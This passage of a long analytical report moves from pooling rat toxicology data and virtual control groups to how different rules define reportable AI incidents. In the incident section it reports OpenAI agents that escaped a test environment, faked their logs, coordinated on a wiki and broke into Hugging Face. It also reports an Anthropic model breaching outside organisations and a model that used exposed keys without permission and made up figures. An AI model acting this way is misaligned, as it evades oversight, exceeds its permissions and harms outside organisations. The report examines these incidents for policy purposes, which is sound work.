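| At least 1 | 18% | 57% |
| At least 2 | 1.6% | 19% |
| At least 3 | 0.09% | 4% |

Snyder and colleagues conclude that the result would be unlikely by chance in the one-month study, so the drug is the likely cause. They add that nobody could be reasonably sure of the cause in a six-month study. They are right about the six-month study, but the evidence from the one-month study is weak, because about 18% of harmless drugs would have at least one such case in the high-dose group by chance.

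They do refer to the chance of "this pattern", which might mean the results for all four groups together. The chance of exactly one case, in the high-dose group and nowhere else, is about 9% with a background rate of 2% but about 3% with a background rate of 8%, because a common lesion would usually have turned up in the other groups too. The pattern would then be less likely in older rats, which is the opposite of what they say. Their argument works only for the high-dose group by itself, where the figure is 18%.

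A real study also checks for many kinds of lesion, which makes chance findings more likely. Suppose a pathologist looks for 40 unrelated kinds, each with a background rate of 2%. Even if the drug is harmless, about seven of them will turn up in at least one high-dose rat, so toxicologists look for other signs of harm, such as raised liver enzymes in the same animal or more cases at higher doses.

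The background rate is more useful when there are two cases. Two or more cases among ten young rats would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time, which is a good reason to suspect the drug. Among older rats, it would happen 19% of the time. A toxicologist who used the wrong age group would therefore misjudge how likely it was that the drug was responsible.

### When the layout matches and the words do not

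A database search for liver necrosis works only if the pathologists used the term "necrosis". The search for "cellularity, increased" (more cells than normal in a tissue) missed cases because many pathologists had used other terms. When Snyder and colleagues merged the terms, the rate among control animals rose from 0.69% to 6.41% in the lung, but only from 2.41% to 2.75% in the spleen.

They used xptcleaner, a program that comes with sendigR. A toxicologist first writes a list that pairs each variant term with a preferred one. The program turns the list into a mapping, applies it to the SEND files and saves the cleaned versions. When Snyder and colleagues wrote about it, it covered ten vocabularies, including sex, species, tissue, severity and type of finding. They say files need this cleaning because laboratories apply the standard inconsistently, use different versions of it and add different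 terms to the extensible lists.

Some of the merged terms had different meanings, however. "Alveolar macrophages, increased" was an approved term in the vocabulary and refers to a particular kind of immune cell in the air sacs of the lung. A pathologist who used it had followed the standard and had been more precise than one who wrote "cellularity, increased". Snyder and colleagues merged the two because they wanted a rate for all types of cell. They also merged "aggregate" and "follicles, increased", and another toxicologist might have left one of these out.

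So 6.41% is the better measure of how often the lung had too many cells of any kind. Someone studying a drug that might attract macrophages to the lung would want the narrower term and should not use the merged files. SEND keeps the pathologist's original wording in its own column, so they can go back to it. If two companies publish rates from merged terms, they need to publish the mapping too, or readers won't know whether the rates refer to the same thing.

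These animals' records all had the same layout, with the finding in the same column of the same table. A program could search them without an error message and return 6 cases in the lung, although a broader definition would have found 56. Before SEND, an analyst with reports in different formats would at least have noticed that they were hard to compare. A shared layout removes that warning, so an analyst can easily calculate a wrong rate if the terms still differ.

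### How companies fill in the same form differently

The FDA and BioCelerate set up a joint working group in 2019 to deal with problems like this. Mulero (2019), in *FDA and BioCelerate Join Forces on Nonclinical Research*, reports that the group would look for differences in how companies apply SEND that hinder analysis of studies from different sources.

In *Leveraging the Value of CDISC SEND Data Sets for Cross-Study Analysis*, Carfagna, Anderson and colleagues (2020) tried to answer a typical question about microscopic findings in control animals, using more than 1,800 studies that companies had sent to the FDA. They listed the information the question required and checked how often companies had supplied each item. The rates ranged from 6% to 99%.

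Blank fields reduce the number of studies a search can use, especially when it needs several fields. If a search needs five fields, and companies fill in each one 90% of the time independently of the others, only 59% of the studies will have all five. If one field is filled in only 6% of the time, a search of 1,800 studies that needs it can use at most about 108. Those studies may also be atypical, since a company that fills in a field most others leave blank may be more careful in other ways.

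Where companies had left a field blank too often, or where it had no controlled vocabulary, Carfagna and colleagues wrote scripts to recover the information from elsewhere in the files. The scripts worked well for identifying study phase, control animals and microscopic findings, but were unreliable for the name of the vehicle (the substance that carries the drug into the animal), the animal supplier and the test facility. A script can't easily determine whether two slightly different company names refer to the same laboratory, so people would have to agree on the names first.

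Even studies from a single company can be hard to compare. *Analysis of rat toxicology studies* describes how researchers assembled data on 16,110 control rats from 1,163 studies in the archive of the drug company Roche, covering 1971 to 2022. They had to standardise the formats, units and terms, and experts then had to deal with biologically impossible values. Companies that pool their data face these inconsistencies within each company's records, as well as differences between companies.

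Toxicologists would often want the fields that the scripts could not handle. In *Published Papers*, TransCelerate includes the effects of vehicles among the questions it hopes to answer with pooled studies, and that requires knowing which vehicle each animal received. The test facility matters because pathologists at one laboratory may record very slight damage that those at another would leave out.

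Suppose the 2% background rate for liver necrosis came from two laboratories with equal numbers of rats, one reporting 1% and the other 3%. The chance of at least one case among ten healthy rats would be about 10% at the first laboratory and 26% at the second. A toxicologist who could not separate the two laboratories' data would use 18% for both.

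## When the shared format leaves out what matters

Knowing which laboratory an animal came from is not always enough, because a laboratory can change its own methods. Researchers at the German drug company Bayer found such a change when they tried to replace live control rats with records of earlier ones. The change had shifted the calcium level in the rats' blood more than the drug being studied did, and their SEND files did not record it.

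### Control animals from old studies

A virtual control group consists of control animals from past studies. Toxicologists compare the dosed animals with this group instead of with some or all of the live controls. Controls make up about a quarter of the animals in a conventional study, according to the *Standard Operating Procedure for the Implementation of Virtual Control Groups* from VICT3R, a European consortium that includes several drug companies. Replacing all the live controls would therefore save up to a quarter of the animals.

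The simplest way to build a virtual control group is to pick past studies that resemble the new one and randomly draw as many control animals from them as the new study would have used. Toxicologists then run their usual statistical tests. To check the method, they can take an old study that had live controls, replace those with virtual ones and see whether they reach the same conclusions.

Virtual controls need to match the dosed animals more closely than historical records ordinarily do, because a fully virtual group replaces the live controls instead of supplementing them. If the virtual group's calcium level is too high, a drug that raises calcium can look harmless.

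### Two peaks in the calcium data

*Hurdles and signposts on the road to virtual control groups*, a paper by Bayer researchers, started with 114 rat studies in SEND format. The researchers kept only studies that began between 2011 and 2021 and used male rats of one strain, six to nine weeks old at the start, from two suppliers. All the rats had received the same vehicle by stomach tube, and the same Bayer laboratory took all the measurements. Thirty studies with calcium results remained.

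The rats' calcium levels formed two peaks, at 2.87 and 2.55 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), although rats this similar should have had similar levels. A plot by year showed a sharp drop between 2016 and 2017. Neither a change of supplier nor a change in the method of analysis explained the drop.

The answer came from a conversation with the study director. The laboratory had switched from carbon dioxide to isoflurane to anaesthetise rats before taking blood. Carbon dioxide can raise blood calcium, while isoflurane lowers it. The researchers had to search the study reports by hand to find which anaesthetic each study had used. The anaesthetic was a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that differs between two groups and affects the result, so its effect can be mistaken for the drug's.

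To see how much damage this could do, the researchers took a 2018 study in which the drug had raised calcium. The study used four groups of ten male rats, all anaesthetised with isoflurane. The live controls averaged 2.57 mmol/L and the high-dose rats 2.69, a difference of 0.12. Calcium levels differed by 0.32 mmol/L between the two anaesthetics, nearly three times as much.

They replaced the ten live controls with ten historical ones, drawn at random, and repeated this 500 times. Each time they ran Dunnett's test, which compares several dosed groups with one control group and allows for the extra chances of a false alarm that several comparisons bring. They counted how often the test gave the same result as in the original study:

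| Group | Mean calcium (mmol/L) | Original result | Same result, anaesthetics mixed | Same result, isoflurane only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low dose | 2.57 | No significant difference | 52% | 74% |
| Middle dose | 2.64 | Significant increase | 2% | 97% |
| High dose | 2.69 | Significant increase | 5% | 100% |

With mixed controls, the increase in calcium at the high dose disappeared in 92% of draws and became a significant decrease in another 3%. At the middle dose, 15% of draws showed a significant decrease. A toxicologist could have concluded that the drug had no effect on calcium, or even lowered it.

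The mixed controls failed partly because their average was 2.69 mmol/L, the same as that of the high-dose rats. They also varied too much, with a standard deviation of 0.20 compared with 0.06 among the live controls. The averages imply that about 44% of the historical rats had received carbon dioxide. Given the standard deviation for each anaesthetic (0.14 for carbon dioxide and 0.07 for isoflurane), the variance of the mixture should be:

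0.44 × 0.14² + 0.56 × 0.07² + 0.44 × 0.56 × 0.32² ≈ 0.009 + 0.003 + 0.025 = 0.037

The square root is 0.19, close to the reported figure. The last term, which comes from the gap between the anaesthetics, makes up about two thirds of the total. Adding more studies with the same mixture of anaesthetics would not reduce that term.

Even with the anaesthetic matched, the low-dose group still differed significantly from the virtual controls in 26% of draws, although it had not differed from the live ones. The isoflurane controls averaged 2.54 mmol/L, slightly less than the live controls, which probably made the low-dose rats' values look high.

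Results for other measurements were mixed. For phosphate, which is closely linked to calcium, matching the anaesthetic raised agreement at the high dose from 4% to 83%. For body weight, which the anaesthetic should not affect, agreement in the low-dose group fell from 94% to 76%, perhaps because the remaining studies differed from the 2018 study in some other way. These figures all come from reanalysing one study, so other drugs and laboratories could give quite different percentages.

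### Keeping some of the live controls

The researchers also tried replacing only some of the live controls. They kept the animals with the highest and lowest starting weights, then added only historical rats whose calcium was within two standard deviations of the kept animals' average. This should exclude many of the carbon dioxide rats even if nobody knows that the anaesthetic changed.

Keeping five of the ten live controls reproduced the original result for every dose in all 500 draws, even when the anaesthetic was unknown. The paper is inconsistent about the results when only two controls were kept. Its results table lists the middle and high doses as "100% consistently non-significant", which would mean the drug's effect disappeared in every draw, but according to the text, the original result was reproduced in every draw for both doses.

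The text is probably right and the table is probably a misprint. The paper defines a consistent result as one that agrees with the original. The original increases were significant at both doses, so a result at either dose cannot be both consistent and non-significant. The discussion also describes keeping two animals as a significant improvement.

Even so, keeping five animals left half of the control group unchanged, so much of the agreement behind its perfect score was to be expected. The safeguard also worked less well for phosphate, because the researchers had selected the historical rats by their calcium levels. With two live controls, the high-dose phosphate result matched the original in only 66% of draws. A toxicology study includes around 75 such blood and urine measurements, and historical rats that match on one may not match on another.

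Another advantage of live controls is that they share the treated animals' conditions during the study. If an infection spreads through the animal house, it can affect the controls too, so toxicologists are less likely to blame the drug for its effects.

### Why one study could not reveal the problem

All of Bayer's files were in SEND format, but checking them against the format would not have revealed the change of anaesthetic. Such a check confirms that a file has the required fields and permitted terms, but not that those fields include everything that affects the result. An AI evaluation record could likewise pass a format check while omitting a setting that changes the score.

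The missing field was also hard to notice before the researchers combined the studies. When a study used one anaesthetic throughout, it affected the dosed rats and their controls alike, so the comparison between them was still fair. The anaesthetic mattered only when someone compared rats from different studies. People who design a format for reporting single studies may therefore leave out a field that pooling requires, and have no reason to notice until pooling begins.

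Bayer's researchers could at least ask a colleague and open the old reports. This is harder when the records belong to several companies, as in the ViCoG (Virtual Control Group) database, to which Bayer, Merck, Novartis, Roche and Sanofi contributed. *Retrospective analysis of clinical laboratory parameters in Han Wistar rat controls* (Kellner, Amberg and colleagues, 2025) covers blood measurements from 1,288 of the database's studies, dating from 1988 to 2022.

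The data arrived in SEND or a similar format but needed a lot of cleaning. Curators corrected spellings, moved misplaced details to the right field and merged different names for the same test, which reduced 821 test names to 136. They also reduced 125 units to 24. Only 457,605 of about 780,000 relevant measurements had a body weight, a study year and the other details the analysis needed.

Some errors were obvious. Seven creatinine values were 24 mmol/L or more, while all the others were below 0.2, so someone had probably entered the wrong unit. Kellner and colleagues removed these and 140 other extreme values. They kept some suspiciously high sodium values because no clear gap separated them from the rest, so any cut-off would have been arbitrary.

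They could not recover every missing fact, so they used substitutes. The files rarely gave a rat's exact age, and they used its weight instead. They used the company and the year of the study to represent everything else that might have differed, such as diet, staff and laboratory methods. Then they calculated partial eta squared for each factor, which is roughly the share of the variation it explains after allowing for the other factors. By convention, 0.14 or more is a large effect. These are some of the results for male rats:

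| Measurement | Body weight | Company | Study year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium | 0.006 | 0.129 | 0.183 |
| Glucose | 0.020 | 0.331 | 0.097 |
| Potassium | 0.007 | 0.255 | 0.114 |
| Phosphate | 0.398 | 0.095 | 0.040 |

Phosphate depends mainly on how far the rat has grown, which the files record reasonably well through its weight. For the other three measurements, including potassium, the company and year matter much more than weight. Something about how the companies ran their studies must account for most of the difference, but the database doesn't contain enough detail to identify it.

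A toxicologist could avoid the problem by drawing controls only from one company's recent studies, but would lose most of the benefit of pooling data with other companies.

It is unclear whether the database now includes the anaesthetic. The Bayer paper reports that the researchers added it to the common database, but Kellner and colleagues write that this level of detail "remains unaddressed". Perhaps Bayer's additions covered only its own studies, or did not reach the version Kellner and colleagues used.

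### A field that companies mostly left blank

*Analysis of rat toxicology studies*, which tested virtual controls for liver enzymes, reports a different problem with the vehicle. SEND has a field for the vehicle, but only 16% of the studies in Roche's archive had it filled in, and those 189 studies described the vehicle in 119 ways. Roche's researchers could not use it to match animals, although they knew it could matter. In one of the company's studies, an oil vehicle had raised cholesterol and lowered protein in the blood.

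The researchers deliberately matched on a fairly short list of variables, including strain, sex, starting weight, route of dosing and study year, but not supplier or laboratory. Formats, units and terms were cleaned, and experts in clinical pathology reviewed the normal ranges for the enzymes. The researchers then excluded from the virtual controls the 1.6% of measurements outside these ranges.

Researchers reanalysed 40 studies, building 100 virtual control groups for each. This gave 657 comparisons between a dosed group and its controls, each for one enzyme in one sex. In 46.9% of the comparisons, all 100 virtual groups gave an effect within the original study's confidence interval. In 2.6%, none did. When the researchers kept half of the live controls, these figures improved to 76.7% and 0.15%, though they attribute the improvement to the overlap in the data.

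The confidence interval test is lenient because many of the original studies had only four to six controls of each sex, which made their intervals wide. An effect could fall within the interval even if it was statistically significant with one set of controls and not with the other. At least 90% of the virtual control groups passed the test in 68.5% of comparisons, but at least 90% agreed with the original on statistical significance in only 43.8%.

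The 17 complete failures, which came from ten studies, are the most informative cases. In each one, the live controls had unusually high or low enzyme levels compared with controls in other studies. The researchers suspect that these studies differed in some way that wasn't recorded. If so, the difference probably affected the dosed rats too, and the live controls were the better comparison because their unusual levels reflected the same conditions.

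Recording more fields and matching on them would help, but each added match reduces the number of animals available. Of Roche's control rats, 7,738 (fewer than half) were of the most common strain and had been dosed by mouth. Matching on the vehicle as well would leave far fewer. *A practical approach for regulatory acceptance of virtual control groups* describes the variety of vehicles as a cause of severe fragmentation in the pool of historical controls. Pooling several companies' records makes it easier to find enough matching animals, but also brings in more unrecorded differences.

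### Searching for changes that nobody recorded

The ViCoG database has since become part of a larger one, run by VICT3R, that held 6,444 studies by December 2025. VICT3R's procedure for choosing virtual controls requires or recommends matching on many factors, including laboratory, supplier, housing and vehicle. It doesn't include the anaesthetic, even though it cites the Bayer paper and recommends that paper's method of plotting measurements over time.

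The procedure also suggests limiting the choice to recent studies, such as those from the last five years. This would not have protected Bayer's 2018 study, because the laboratory had not yet switched to isoflurane for most of the preceding five years.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has so far been cautious. Its *Draft Qualification opinion for Virtual Control Groups* (2026) would accept virtual controls only in preliminary rat studies that help toxicologists choose doses for a later, more rigorous study. When the companies reanalysed eight studies using virtual controls, the highest dose without observed harm stayed the same in all eight, although some individual findings disappeared and new ones appeared. Limiting virtual controls to preliminary studies seems sensible because toxicologists could still catch a mistake in the later study.

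Dammann, Vaas and colleagues (2026), in *Changepoint detection for identifying stable time periods in historical control data*, developed a way to search the VICT3R database for shifts like the one at Bayer. Their program divides a series of measurements into periods with different averages. It chooses the division that minimises:

misfit within the periods + β × number of changes

The program finds many changes when β is small, some of them trivial, and only the clearest when β is large. Dammann and colleagues found that a standard setting was too sensitive, partly because rats from the same study resemble one another. A subject expert on the team looked at the graphs and chose a β 12.5 times as large.

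This choice strongly affects how much data can be pooled. Across 27 blood measurements in male rats of one strain, the standard β implied that only the last five months of records were stable enough to pool, while the expert's β implied that 13 years were. A β only a fifth smaller than the expert's reduced this to three years.

Recent changes are also the hardest to detect. In simulations with 100 studies, the program missed a moderate shift (two standard deviations) in 66% of runs when only ten studies followed it. A company that has just changed its methods may therefore contribute mismatched records for some time before the program detects the change.

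When the program finds a shift, people still have to work out the cause. For one liver enzyme, Dammann and colleagues traced a shift to a single company, whose rats had changed markedly in weight. They could do this because the database included body weights. If the cause had been the anaesthetic, someone would probably have had to ask the company.

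## Which AI events count as reportable incidents

Bayer's researchers could ask about the missing anaesthetic because the studies were on file, but nobody can ask about an AI incident that was never recorded. Whether an incident is recorded depends on the definition the developer follows, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on a definition as of July 2025. Since then, California and New York have adopted one definition, the European Union has begun to enforce another, and OpenAI has written a third for itself.

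### Seven rules side by side

The broadest definitions come from organisations that collect reports but cannot require them. The AI Incident Database accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) calls an event that leads to harm an AI "incident", and one that could plausibly lead to harm, including a near miss, an AI "hazard". *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) explains that the harm can be financial or reputational, and can arise while a company is still developing a system.

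The EU's AI Act requires more severe harm. It defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents. Article 55 also requires reports from providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. A code of practice sets out how companies that sign it, including OpenAI, should meet the Article 55 duty.

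California's SB 53, a 2025 law, covers developers of frontier models, again meaning the most capable. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four parts:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
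3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the threshold for catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion. The paper also quotes a wider version of the casualty threshold that includes property damage. It cites section 1107 of the law, while the law firm O'Melveny places developers' reporting duties in section 22757, so California may define "catastrophe" twice.

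California's legislators chose this narrow scope on purpose. According to a California State Assembly analysis, changes to the bill included limiting some kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. New York's RAISE Act originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but its amended version uses California's definition.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, is much wider. It defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The behaviour need not have harmed anyone. Any employee can flag a case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment staff decide whether to publish it.

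| Rule | Near misses | Tests and internal use | Severity needed | Who reports, to whom and how fast | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Count | Not excluded | Any alleged harm or near harm | Anyone, to the database, at any time | Voluntary |
| OECD | Count as hazards | Count | Any harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | Nobody has to report; the OECD's monitor collects news stories | Not a law |
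| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Don't count | Don't count before release | Death, serious harm, or a breach of fundamental rights | Provider to a national authority, in 2, 10 or 15 days | Postponed |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | No clear deadline | Disputed for unreleased models | A cybersecurity breach or serious harm | Provider to the EU's AI Office, in 5 days for a breach and 15 for most serious harm | Underlying duty in force |
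| California, SB 53 | Only deception that raises catastrophic risk | Count, except deception that a test was designed to elicit | Injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services, in 15 days; to an appropriate authority in 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | Developer to the state, in 72 hours | From January 2027 |
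| OpenAI's framework | Count | Count | None | OpenAI to the public, in 6 or 12 business days; no deadline for large investigations | Voluntary |

The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports the deadlines in the EU code. The New York governor's office announced the state's 72-hour deadline when the governor signed the Act in December 2025.

Of these rules, only SB 53 and Article 55 currently legally require developers to report incidents. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

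The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until then. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, Mondaq, 2026).

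### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of its models' hacking ability. Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop models from carrying out dangerous tasks, to find the limits of what the models could do. The test environment was supposed to be highly isolated.

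According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, OpenAI's agents used a software flaw to reach the internet. They left messages for one another on a message board, faked parts of their activity logs and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents found the board, and about 700 joined the attack in July.

The break-in meets the two broad definitions. Hugging Face is an organisation outside OpenAI, and an attack on its servers is at least an alleged harm to property, so the AI Incident Database could accept it. The OECD's definition covers harm from developing a system, so it applies even though the models were still being tested. If Hugging Face spent money investigating the attack and repairing its systems, the event was an incident, not just a hazard.

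At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local doesn't report which part of the definition he had in mind, but most of the answer follows from the text. There are no reports that anyone was hurt, which rules out the first and third parts, and nothing suggests that the damage came anywhere near the $1 billion required by the second.

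The fourth part is harder to dismiss because agents that fake their logs are deceiving the company that monitors them. The quoted text exempts only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and this one was designed to test hacking, although Mission Local describes SB 53 as covering incidents outside an evaluation. Officials could still argue that the deception didn't show a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. That is a judgement about how close the agents came to something much worse, and another official could reasonably have decided differently.

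New York would presumably reach the same result under the same words, although its officials will have to interpret them for themselves.

OpenAI notified the European Commission, which confirmed this on 23 July. According to its technical report, published in August, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the deadline ran from that discovery, the notice met the code's five-day limit for a cybersecurity breach. The event was easier to report in Europe than in California largely because a breach can count under the code even if nobody is injured.

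OpenAI may not have had to notify the Commission of the break-in, which Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 applies to models already on it. According to The Next Web, OpenAI has said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it never released.

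The weakness in this argument is that two models took part. Swissinfo names the other as GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was already on the EU market, its provider might have had a duty to report Sol's actions, even if the research model did more. OpenAI may also have notified the Commission as a precaution, since an unnecessary report would hurt it much less than a fine.

The question was still open in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the case raises doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked them for more information.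 A model from Anthropic, the second company, had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Under OpenAI's own framework, the break-in would have gone into the "Large Investigation" track, which has no deadline, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). OpenAI could therefore have taken longer to publish its most serious known incident than a minor one, such as a model uploading a file to cite it. Complex cases involving another company do take longer to understand, but a pool that received reports only when OpenAI published them would be missing its most important cases for an unknown length of time.

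### What each rule would put into a pool

Other incidents that came to light after the break-in show how different the resulting pools would be. In May and June, thousands of OpenAI agents had used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, as a message board. In May, OpenAI agents also used RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Independent researchers say the agents tried to exploit a security flaw there, but OpenAI says it could not confirm this.

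A pool based on California's definition would have no record of Hugging Face, the wiki or the Anthropic break-ins, because SB 53 covered none of them, according to Mission Local. An analyst could apply the rule of three to the resulting count of zero. The limit would apply to injuries, catastrophes and dangerous deception, but not to break-ins, of which there had been several.

A pool of EU reports would depend heavily on how each developer interprets "serious". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that by 18 September OpenAI had filed a report on Hugging Face but not on RubyGems. Euractiv attributes this to the Act being unclear about how severe an incident must be, and says OpenAI may be using a fairly restrictive interpretation. A rival that interpreted the Act more broadly would file more reports and look less safe as a result.

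It is unclear whether this pool would include the wiki. Euractiv says that OpenAI did not report it, but ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) and The Next Web both quote the Commission's spokesman confirming in early September that it had received a report. His confirmation seems the stronger evidence. He would not say when the report arrived, so OpenAI may have sent it only after the story became public, and Euractiv may have meant that OpenAI did not report the incident on time.

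OpenAI's framework would produce the most detailed pool, including cases that no law covers. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes the first six. In one, a model looked for exposed access keys, used them without permission and then made up the figures it had failed to find. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* notes OpenAI's warning that the six reports do not cover all known cases or show how often misalignment occurs.

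The framework also replaces an earlier internal threshold. OpenAI had not disclosed the wiki activity because it did not consider it a security incident and thought it resembled behaviour it had already reported. The second reason is a particular problem for pooling, because if a company leaves out repeats of a known failure, analysts can see which types of failure it has had but can't work out how often each one happens.

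So far the framework covers only OpenAI. If OpenAI published every harmless lapse and its rivals published only break-ins, a combined list would make OpenAI look the least safe. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI hopes other developers will adopt similar standards and that it plans to work with them on more objective criteria.

The AI Incident Database leaves out fewer kinds of incidents than the laws do, but it depends on events becoming public. OpenAI knew about the wiki for some time before outside researchers exposed it. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also disclosed incidents months after they happened. A pool of public cases therefore partly reflects which companies outsiders have examined most closely.

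### One incident or 700

Developers with the same threshold could still report very different numbers of incidents, because nobody has settled when an AI incident begins and ends, or whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Sidhu and colleagues list both questions among the open problems.

The two best-documented cases of 2026 could each have many different counts. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack found more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' board. ABC Color gives the figures for the wiki:

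| What someone counts | Hugging Face | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns | 1 | 1 |
| Outside organisations or sites | 1 | 1 |
| Agents | About 700 in the attack, or 1,200 on the message board | 3,103 |
| Messages, files or edits | Over 70,000 | 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages |

The figure in the last row also varies by source. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives roughly 17,000 posts for the wiki, and The Next Web gives roughly 18,000. The difference may come from whether edits were counted as posts.

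Aviation largely avoids this problem because an accident belongs to a flight, which has a clear beginning and end. AI agents have no obvious equivalent of a flight. Küsters describes how OpenAI found the agents' message board, reset it and closed the weaknesses that had allowed it. A model that was still running rebuilt the board within two days, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. This could count as one interrupted incident or as two, the second of which showed that the fix had failed.

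Organizations count incidents inconsistently. OpenAI put 27 cases of a model rewriting its own summaries into a single report. Euronews counts Anthropic's three break-ins as one incident. The OECD allows one incident to include "a series of events" and accepts that many small incidents can add up to a serious one, but it doesn't explain where a series ends.

SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding up related events, according to Gomez and colleagues. This matters most when each event does limited harm. Their example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which every hour produced about 6,700 sexual or intimate images of people who had not consented. One such image might rate 2 or 3 on their five-point severity scale and would not trigger a report on its own, but the images together rated 4 or 5.

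Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires banks and other financial firms to combine computer incidents that have the same root cause. Suppose two developers each release an agent with a flaw that makes it delete files, and each flaw affects 40 customers. Counting by root cause gives two incidents, and counting by customer gives 80. If one developer counts by root cause and the other by customer, the pool contains 41 incidents, which is neither the number of flaws nor the number of customers affected.

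Counting incidents by root cause seems the better default because it shows how many separate problems developers need to fix. It also prevents one swarm of agents from outweighing every other incident in the pool. But it hides how widely a failure spread, so each record would also need the number of agents, organisations and harmful actions. An analyst could then calculate the other totals. The record should also show whether the failure returned after a developer tried to fix it, because a failed fix is important evidence.

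This approach is hard to apply in practice because developers may have to report within days, often before they know the cause. Two reports may turn out to describe the same flaw, or one report may cover two flaws, so whoever runs the pool must be able to merge and split records. Some harms also have no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 people a week who use ChatGPT show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Nobody can sensibly divide this into incidents, and Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring the rate and raising an alarm when it changes abnormally.

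### How wide the threshold should be

The main advantage of a narrow threshold is that people can apply it consistently. Two developers will nearly always agree on whether somebody died, but they may disagree on whether somebody came close to dying. But narrow rules can still be vague. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer would have to list every relevant EU obligation before it could tell whether its model had breached fundamental rights. They prefer measurable limits such as DORA's, which include whether an incident affects more than 10% of users or lasts more than 24 hours.

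A narrow threshold also limits the workload. OpenAI's definition of misalignment could include any answer that ignores an instruction, and a popular model might give many of those a day. Sidhu and colleagues note that staff already have to sort through large numbers of alerts, and that this gets harder as monitoring grows. California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

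Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether this will hold in practice. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. If so, lowering the reporting threshold could add more reports from candid developers than from secretive ones, making the pool larger but less fair.

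The case for a wide threshold is that harmful events are too rare for developers to learn much from them. Paper Notes' *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, an online summary of the paper of that name, gives an estimate of 300 near misses for every harmful event. If events occur independently, the chance error in a count of *n* is roughly 1/√*n* of the count. At that ratio, the error would be about 58% for a pool of three harmful events and about 3% for the corresponding 900 near misses.

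The estimate of 300 warrants some caution because the same summary reports that 82% of safety events in hospitals cause no injury and 18% cause minor injury, which implies only four or five harmless events for each harmful one. The two figures probably come from studies that classified events differently.

A precise count of near misses helps predict harm only if the ratio of near misses to harms is known. The FDA has such a ratio for liver injury. Nobody knows how many escapes from a test environment occur for each disaster, and that ratio will probably change as models become more capable. For now, near misses are better evidence of how safeguards fail than of how often people will be hurt.

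That is the main use that GovAI, a research organisation, has in mind. Its policy brief of September 2026, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, makes seven recommendations:

1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell reliably whose agent was responsible.
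5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
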